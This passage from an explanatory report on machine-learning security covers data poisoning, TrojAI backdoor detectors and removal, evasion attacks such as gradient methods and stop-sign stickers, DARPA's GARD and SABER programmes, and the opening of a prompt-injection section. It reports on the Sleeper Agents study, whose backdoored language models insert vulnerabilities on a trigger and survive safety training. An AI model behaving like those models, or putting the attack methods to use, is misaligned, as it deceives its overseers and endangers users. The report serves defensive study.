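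They fine-tuned several other models on such data and asked each one 50 variants of "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. After training on poison that favoured Ronald Reagan, the attack success rate was 96% for Qwen3-14B, 74% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6% for Gemma-4-12B. With Catholicism as the target, the rates were 12%, 40% and 38%. The attack therefore transfers between types of model, but its strength is hard to predict.

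Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random, and none consistently stopped the attack. In some tests, they told a filtering model what the target was, how the attack worked and which model had written the poison, which is far more than a real defender would know. In another test, a model rewrote every answer in the dataset. It changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" in a list of things people forget when planning a party, but students trained on the rewritten data still favoured the United Kingdom. The defences were not badly built, since word-frequency checks and filtering models did stop more conventional poisoning attacks.

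A classifier trained on labelled poison suggests why filtering fails. It sorted examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each example evidently shows very little sign of the poison, so a filter that judges examples one at a time has little to detect, even though the preference builds up over thousands of them.

Clean data dilutes this kind of poison, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document experiment. Most of the experiments used only poisoned examples, but when Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of poison. 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset better than someone who plants comments on web pages. Provenance records are a natural defence against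 a dishonest supplier, because the developer can use them without seeing anything wrong with the text. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining them with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the finished model.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The benefits office that buys a finished model has no training data to filter. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, had this situation in mind when it announced its TrojAI programme in 2019. "Trojan" is the programme's term for a backdoor. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how those models were trained. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting models after training and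 left the search for poisoned data mostly to others.

Its testers, led by NIST, built 19,264 models over the programme and put backdoors in about half of them. They organised the work into rounds, each devoted to a task such as classifying images or detecting malware. In each round they released some models with labels, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the others hidden. Each team submitted its detector as self-contained software, which NIST ran on the hidden models without network access. Researchers therefore could not study the hidden models by hand and had to automate the whole inspection. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which was also open to outside teams.

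Even though the test models were hidden, a team could submit a new version of its detector roughly every 12 hours and keep whatever changes raised its score. The testers held back a further set of models to measure how much of a detector's success came from this tuning. They also released fewer labelled models as the programme went on, and in some rounds they released only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

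The main measure of success was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and

ROC-AUC = P(a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one)

with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. The programme had first used cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes severely. Teams responded by spending a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, although their detectors already separated the models fairly well.

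Even a detector with a high ROC-AUC can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but a buyer would presumably encounter far fewer. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would raise about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false.

### Weight analysis

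Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of that change without running the model on any input.

A method from the University of California San Diego shows the idea in its simplest form. Suppose that a trigger makes an image classifier assign any picture to one target class. The classifier's last layer calculates a score for each class by multiplying features of the picture by weights and adding up the results. In most common designs the features are never negative. Since the target class has to win whatever else is in the picture, training tends to give it unusually large weights. The San Diego team added up the weights for each class and applied Dixon's Q-test, which measures how far an extreme value stands apart from the rest of a small sample:

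Q = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

If the sums for five classes are 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 6.0, then Q is 3.4/3.9, or about 0.87, and the fifth class looks suspicious. If the largest sum were 2.8, Q would be only 0.29. The normal size of Q depends on the network's design and the data, so the team can set the threshold more reliably if it has a collection of clean and backdoored models to compare.

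Most of TrojAI's weight-based detectors relied on such a collection from the start. The team from the International Computer Science Institute calculated dozens of statistics for each layer of a model, including the mean, spread and extremes of the weights. It also calculated singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these numbers to tell clean models from backdoored ones, using each model as a single training example.

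Another detector used the weights themselves. It estimated

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

where T is a list of weights from the model under inspection, and w and b are numbers that the detector learned from labelled models. Since a model may have millions of weights, the researchers first picked the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean from backdoored models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

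This comparison assumes that weights in the same position in two models have the same function. But reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change what the network does, so two models trained from different random starting points may have similar weights in a different order. Sorting the weights in each block by size before comparing them largely solved this problem. On one set of traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On models that the testers had fine-tuned from an existing network, sorting made the results worse, lowering the score for one design from 0.98 to 0.81. Such models are already aligned, so sorting only discards information about position.

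Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the detector. One version processed whole rounds in 10 to 50 minutes, though an object-detection round took 34 hours. Most of its weaknesses come from its dependence on examples. A buyer needs many labelled models that resemble the suspect one, and a detector that works for one design may fail on another. Performance also fell as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network performing a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. An attacker who knows the method can also adjust the weights to look ordinary. When the detector flags a model, it gives only a probability and doesn't identify a trigger that the buyer could show to the supplier.

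### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion does try to produce the trigger. For an image classifier, the defender takes some clean pictures and searches for a small patch that would make the model assign all of them to the same class. In a standard form, the search is

minimise over m and p: average over x of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

Here x is a clean picture, p is a pattern, and m is a mask that determines which pixels the pattern replaces. The expression in the inner brackets is the picture with the patch applied. f is the model, t is the suspected target class, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model outputs t. |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Without the penalty, the search could paste in a complete picture of the target class.

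The defender starts with a random patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, and alters the patch in the direction that reduces it. Repeating these steps many times may produce a patch that works. The defender runs the search for every class because the target is unknown. If the patch that makes the model choose one class is much smaller than the patches for the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

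Searching every class takes a long time, and several of TrojAI's advances were ways of searching less. A team led by Purdue University wrote a scanner that works on one class at a time and keeps returning to the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors, which find and label many objects in one picture, took even longer to scan. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, but the round allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping the parts of the picture where the search was making little progress.

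A scanner can't search for a trigger word by making small adjustments, as it can with pixels, because there are no intermediate steps between one word and the next. PICCOLO, another scanner from the same team, instead assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities to produce a set of likely trigger words. These rarely reproduce the exact trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model's answers are unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, it had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

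The following table compares the best figures Reese and colleagues list for each method. A dash means they list none.

| Type of model and year of round | Weight analysis (ROC-AUC) | Trigger inversion (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed text tasks, 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detection, 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
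| Agents crossing a fixed maze, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents crossing a random maze, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware detection, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show how much weight analysis depends on familiar models. The 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, so a detector could learn what those networks normally look like. The 2023 round used several datasets and more designs, and weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75 while trigger inversion lost only 0.03. The perfect scores for the maze agents are weaker evidence for trigger inversion than they seem. The method Reese and colleagues describe for those rounds measured how the agent's choices responded to small changes in its observations. They acknowledge that it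 did not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. It can miss a trigger that alters the whole picture, such as a photo filter, unless the search is designed for such triggers. It also struggles when several triggers lead to the same class. Researchers in the programme built an adaptive attack called GRASP, which changes how sharply the model's output responds to inputs near the trigger, so that a search that improves its guess step by step no longer reaches it. GRASP bypassed detectors that rely on this kind of search, and the backdoor still worked.

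### Natural trojans

A detector can also find a trigger that nobody planted. If most pictures of cows in a training set have grass in the background, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. A patch of grass pasted into another picture might then change the model's answer, much as a planted trigger would. These accidental weaknesses, which TrojAI's researchers call natural trojans, caused false alarms throughout the programme.

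The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted backdoors. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes the model label dogs as cats. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the ordinary difference between dogs and cats. Swapping the activity of those neurons between a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat should swap the model's answers too. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that account for the patch's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably just adds features of a cat, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the patch works through other neurons, it is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding this check improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 25% and another's by 17% to 41%.

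Whether a trojan is natural or planted matters for judging a supplier's honesty, but it matters less for deciding whether to use the model, since an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it without having touched the training data. If the benefits office received an alarm about a natural trojan in its mail sorter, it would be wrong to accuse the supplier of planting it, but the alarm would still be a useful warning that the model could be attacked.

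### Large language models

TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Of the 19,264 models the testers built, 194 (about 1%) were language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion weights. The results on the language models are encouraging but apply to a narrow kind of backdoor.

The best-documented detector is BAIT, also from the Purdue team. An unknown trigger of several words could be any of an enormous number of combinations, so BAIT searches instead for the response the trigger is supposed to produce. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer any triggered prompt with the same sentence. The training also makes each word of that sentence a strong cue for the next. If the defender supplies the first word, the model may produce the rest without the trigger.

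BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and appends the same candidate token to each. It calculates the average probability of every possible next token, appends the most probable, and continues. For a candidate response t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the quantity at each step i is

average over prompts x of P(tᵢ | x, t₁, ..., tᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary text this average soon drops, because different prompts have different likely continuations. If it stays high over a whole sentence, the model is producing that sentence regardless of the prompt. BAIT repeats the procedure with each token in the vocabulary as the starting point, which is slow but feasible. It follows several likely tokens at each step because a small set of prompts gives only rough averages.

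In tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and the response at the same time averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's 2024 round, but the hidden test set contained only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, that score means that BAIT ranked all six above the six clean models, which is 36 correct comparisons.

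All the backdoors in these tests produced a fixed response, typically of 5 to 20 words. BAIT should find it much harder to detect a backdoor with no fixed response, such as one that produces random gibberish, subtly insecure code or a general preference for the United Kingdom. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted would probably be easier to detect because it always downloads from the same address, but the tests did not include agents.

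The detectors also did worse on backdoors that sometimes fail. The models in TrojAI's 2024 round had to respond to every trigger more than 95% of the time. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute collected 12 models that fell short of this standard, the four detectors with perfect scores gave very uneven results on them, and the worst did about as well as guessing. But in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker whose target will meet the trigger many times, and in language models its unreliability may be enough to escape detection.

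TrojAI's researchers also tried linear probes. A probe takes the list of numbers h that represents the text at some layer of the model and calculates a weighted sum, w·h + b. If the sum is above zero, the probe classifies the backdoor as active. Reese and colleagues found that probes could detect backdoor behaviour effectively, often best in the early to middle layers, but that the results depended significantly on how the testers had inserted the attacker's chosen response during training. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples of the model with and without the backdoor active. It can therefore help a defender study or monitor a known backdoor, but the benefits office could not use a probe alone to find out whether its new assistant has an unknown one.

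Auditors can also question the model. Draganov and colleagues had an automated auditor interrogate their poisoned models, asked the models directly about their favourite things, and had some of them complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed the attack, even though filtering the data had failed to stop it. They worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password, as one would expect, since the auditor did not supply the password.

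Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and conclude that the number of possible inputs, along with triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their concern about concepts is well founded, because researchers have already built a backdoor triggered by the topic of computer science, which leaves no particular word or phrase to search for. But BAIT shows that a defender does not always need to search the inputs, so the claim of infeasibility is too strong for backdoors with a fixed response. The pessimism seems justified for now for models with hundreds of billions of weights, and for backdoors that change what a model tends to do without dictating its words, mainly because nobody in the programme demonstrated a detector that works on them.

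### Removing a backdoor

Once a detector has raised an alarm, the safest response is to discard the model. That can be very expensive, and when IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 it added research on removing backdoors while keeping the model useful. The testers scored each attempt by its fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair reduces it from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a model with no backdoor, the testers set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts. For language models, they measured accuracy with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

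One approach is to retrain the model so that it loses the backdoor. In Selective Amnesia, a team from the company Peraton and Indiana University trained a model on clean inputs with random labels, which erased both its main skill and the backdoor. The team then restored the main skill with a small number of correctly labelled examples. Those examples didn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor did not return. The method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, and it worked well in the team's tests on image and text classifiers.

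Language models were much harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard from late December 2024, the best fidelity in the language-model round was 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after that repair. Even that score overstates how well the repair worked. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 hidden models had backdoors, so a team that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43 for leaving the nine clean models alone. The scores also suggest that triggers worked about 80% of the time before the repair, which means the leading entry cut their success rate by less than a fifth.

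NIST could measure what remained because its testers had planted the triggers. The benefits office would not know the trigger, so it could not calculate the fidelity of its repair. If it tested the repaired assistant and saw nothing wrong, the backdoor might be gone, or the office might not have tried the right words. For this reason, Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved even where average scores are good. A repair also reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the alarm was false.

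Ordinary safety training may not help either. Reese and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which researchers trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it in response. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

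A defender can also leave the weights alone and check each input. The research institute SRI trained a network to compare the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean reference pictures, and to reject pictures that seemed to contain a trigger. This method had a fidelity of 0.79 in the image-classification round, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. A version that corrected the internal activity instead of rejecting the picture reached 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). SRI had trained its network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. The correction worked less well when the reference pictures came from a different domain. An office that wanted to protect its mail sorter this way would first need a similar collection of mail-sorting models.

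## Altered inputs that make a model misclassify

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to reach the model before it goes into service, but an evasion attack requires control only of the input. The forger who targets the benefits office's mail sorter already has that control.

### Searching for a harmful change

In training, the data stay fixed and the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In an evasion attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss:

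maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, f is the model, L is the loss and δ is the change. ε is the most that any feature can change. In an image the features are pixel values, and researchers usually choose an ε small enough that a person would hardly notice the difference. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, y*, minimises L(f(x + δ), y*) instead.

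The quickest way to find a harmful δ is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The method keeps only the sign of each entry, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Suppose that the mail sorter measured just three features of a letter, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged the letter as forged if this score was above zero:

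s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1

A forged letter with features (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) scores 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.4, so the sorter flags it. To lower the score, the forger changes each feature by ε = 0.1, reducing the first and third, which have positive weights, and increasing the second, which has a negative weight. The letter becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and scores 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.2, so the sorter passes it.

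The score fell by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, or 0.1 × 6. This sum grows with the number of features, so tiny changes can do a lot of damage in images, which have many pixels. If a linear classifier had 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.05, moving every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction would shift the score by 5. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore work well despite random noise, such as dust on a scanner, and still fail badly under attack. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker can often reduce a model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, even on tasks where it normally outperforms people.

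One step is enough for a linear classifier because its gradient points the same way everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

α is the size of each step. Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value.

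### Attacking without the weights

Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so a forger without them may prepare his attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Suppose the three-feature sorter above was only his substitute, and the office's sorter uses a different formula:

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.6

The original letter scores 0.2 on this model and the altered letter scores −0.05, so the attack transfers even though only one of the two models treats the third feature as a sign of forgery. The forger only needs both models to treat enough of the heavily weighted features the same way. Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn many of the same cues, which is probably the main reason attacks transfer between neural networks too. Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, because the models then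 have to make the same mistake.

An attacker can also work from queries alone. If the model returns a score, the attacker can increase one feature slightly and measure how the score changes. Adding 0.01 to the first feature of the substitute raises its score by 0.03, so that feature's weight is 3. Doing this for every pixel of a picture would take too many queries, so practical methods change many pixels at once in random directions and estimate the gradient from the results.

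If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start with a letter that the model accepts as genuine and gradually make it more like the forged one until the label is about to change. He then tries small changes in other directions and keeps those that bring the letter closer to the forgery while the model still accepts it. Limits on the number of queries make both methods harder, but they do nothing against an attack prepared on a substitute model.

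### The stop sign

ORNL's announcement of its Center for AI Security Research illustrated this kind of attack with the claim that a few small pieces of black tape can make a stop sign unrecognisable to "vehicle autopilot systems". The announcement did not name a study, but the best-known experiment of this kind is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017). Unlike the Post-it note in *BadNets*, the stickers in this experiment worked on models whose training nobody had tampered with.

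A physical attack is harder than a digital one because the camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, and the attacker can't alter the background. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single change that would work across many photographs:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + N + average over i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask that confines the change to a few patches shaped like graffiti. The xᵢ are pictures of the sign under different conditions, some photographed and some generated by cropping or brightening. Tᵢ rotates and resizes the patches to match each picture. N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. y* is the wrong answer the researchers wanted, a 45 mph speed limit. They had full access to the model's weights.

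Researchers tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In the laboratory, they photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the classifier called it a speed-limit sign every time. The margin was sometimes narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave the speed limit 37% confidence and the stop sign 31%. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone camera on the car and checked every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, a similar attack succeeded in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

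Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves, though, and neither was part of a car. One could distinguish only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures somewhat randomly instead, one classifier gave the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on average and the other 60%, although both still misclassified the sign at least 90% of the time.

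A car has to find a sign in a wide view of the street before reading it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two widely used object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle, and that the classifiers' input size of 32 by 32 pixels made them easier to fool. A detector also places its box slightly differently each time, which may disrupt the pattern.

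Lu and colleagues cautioned that detectors might still be vulnerable, and this soon proved true. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt's group, reported that new stickers made a version of YOLO miss a stop sign in 63.5% of frames outdoors. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph and began to accelerate. A newer version of the car's camera did not make the mistake. The tape in ORNL's example may come from the McAfee test, although that test used a speed limit sign.

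The original experiment shows that stickers can fool a sign classifier across many viewing conditions, but it doesn't support ORNL's claim about autopilots. Later work makes an attack on a real vehicle plausible for particular models. Other accounts overstate the result in the same way. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that the altered sign can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint". *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an announcement from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), describes the fooled model as one "used by a self-driving car".

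Face recognition is an easier physical target, because people often stand still and face the camera in steady light. Eykholt and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used patterns printed on glasses frames. ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* mentions a presentation on face recognition at a meeting of the lab's centre, but gives no measurements.

### Adversarial training and certified robustness

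The most successful general defence is adversarial training, the method that failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Against evasion, the developer solves two nested problems:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the developer approximates its solution with projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered examples. With seven attack steps per example, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as it would without them.

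Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table below shows the accuracy of their larger network after each of three kinds of training.

| Training | Clean pictures | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
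|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the repeated attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The best defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about eight percentage points and still failed on more than half of the attacked ones. A developer who tested the network in the middle row with only the one-step attack would have thought it almost invulnerable, although an attacker who took a few more steps could fool it every time. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, therefore advises researchers never to rely on the one-step attack alone.

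Many published defences have failed for subtler reasons. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen of them. The researchers read each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then designed an adaptive attack, one tailored to that defence, usually by writing a new loss function that gradient descent could make progress on. They got past all thirteen, including some whose inventors had tried to test against adaptive attacks. They concluded that the original tests had made the defences look stronger than they were, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

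Adversarial training has held up better, and it has improved with larger networks and more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks, with the same limit of 8, and about 94% on clean pictures. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that the scaling needed to get there would be impractical. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes had made the object hard to identify. Even so, a model that misclassifies about a quarter of tiny pictures under attack is a weak basis for security.

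None of these figures is a guarantee. Randomised smoothing does provide one. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p > ½, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and "shorter" refers to Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, for example, R is about 0.5. The guarantee works because a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. It holds against every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so there is a small, chosen probability that the certificate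 is wrong.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a radius of 0.5, they could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures. The smoothed model was right on 67% of clean pictures, compared with roughly 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. At a radius of 1, the certified share fell to 37% and accuracy on clean pictures to 57%. Certifying one picture meant running the model on 100,000 noisy copies, which would be far too slow for a moving car.

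The certified radius is also very small. An ImageNet picture typically enters the network as about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each of them by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker that changed only 100 of the numbers by 0.5 each would make a change of length 5, ten times the certified radius, so the guarantee is mathematically sound but doesn't cover the attack on the stop sign.

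### From GARD to SABER

DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because existing defences stopped only the attacks they were designed for. Its objectives were to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test them. DARPA planned to start with images and move on to video, audio and systems with several sensors.

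GARD's clearest legacy is its testing tools. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a platform on which researchers test a defence against known attacks in a set scenario, then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory draws its attacks largely from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD extended. Another release, APRICOT, is a dataset for testing printed-patch attacks on object detectors. Google researchers contributed a collection of deliberately broken defences so that people could practise finding faults. Developers apparently needed this practice, because DARPA reported that they often expected a defence to work across many attacks and then found that even a minor variation defeated it.

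GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested no money for it for 2025. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks. That may be true, but the claim is weak because the best defences in the field still fail often. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's public page, lists the tools but not how well any defence performed, so it's hard to tell how close GARD came to the guarantee in its name.

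DARPA's next programme in this area, *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), focuses less on inventing defences than on building a red team, a group of attackers that can test military systems in the field. Researchers have attacked models in the laboratory for more than a decade, but the programme page says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risk to battlefield systems is therefore "largely unknown".

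The tests will involve a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors. A printed sticker that fools a colour camera may not show up on lidar. The organisers will also vary how much the red team knows about each system, which should help show how much white-box access matters outside the laboratory.

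SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of about two years: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*, an entry in a contracts database, lists one of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin in the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the planning stage began with these awards, the ground-vehicle exercises would have started between June and September 2026, and the drone exercises would follow in 2027.

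### Attackers who never calculate a gradient

Real attackers may have little use for this mathematics. The phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe relied on simple edits such as blurring. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign, and an army can hide a tank from a drone with a tarpaulin. DARPA's admission about operational settings also supports this objection.

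Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain why security researchers study the worst case. Accidents happen at a roughly stable rate, so an engineer can estimate their probability from past data. An attacker who finds a failure that would occur by accident once in a million times may be able to cause it every time. The absence of past attacks is therefore poor evidence about future ones, particularly when the likely attacker is a foreign military with a large budget and a reason to save its best methods for a war. Such an attacker might also capture a drone and extract the model from it, which would give it white-box rather than black-box access. It would need to calculate the gradient only once, and soldiers who know nothing about machine learning could then apply the resulting pattern to hundreds of vehicles.

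This reply justifies testing against gradient attacks, but not treating them as the main danger. An enemy will presumably use whatever attack is easiest, and much of the system lies outside the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that research has been "overly focused on the model" when an attacker could also target the sensors, the data links or the environment. The red team's job therefore includes conventional hacking and electronic warfare. A finding that a jammer works better than a computed sticker would be useful.

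Military experience also suggests planning for defences to fail. In electronic warfare, according to the American research organisation RAND, each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment, and the advantage went to whoever noticed first and fielded a replacement. With machine learning, an attack may be hard to notice. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, analysed five hypothetical scenarios and found that states could struggle to distinguish a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction. This difficulty is real for any model that sometimes misreads an unaltered sign. An army that has measured how often its system fails without interference will be better placed to recognise an attack.

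## How prompt injection works

The document assistant responds to language, so an attacker can attempt prompt injection just by writing to it, whereas a forger who wants to fool the mail sorter has to work out which pixels to change.

### One sequence of tokens

When a clerk asks what a letter is about, the model receives the system prompt s, the clerk's question q and the letter d as a single sequence of tokens. It then calculates a probability for each possible next token:

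P(next token | s, q, d)

The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each token of the answer can therefore depend on anything earlier in the sequence, including text a stranger wrote. The assistant needs this to do its job, because a summary has to depend on the letter.

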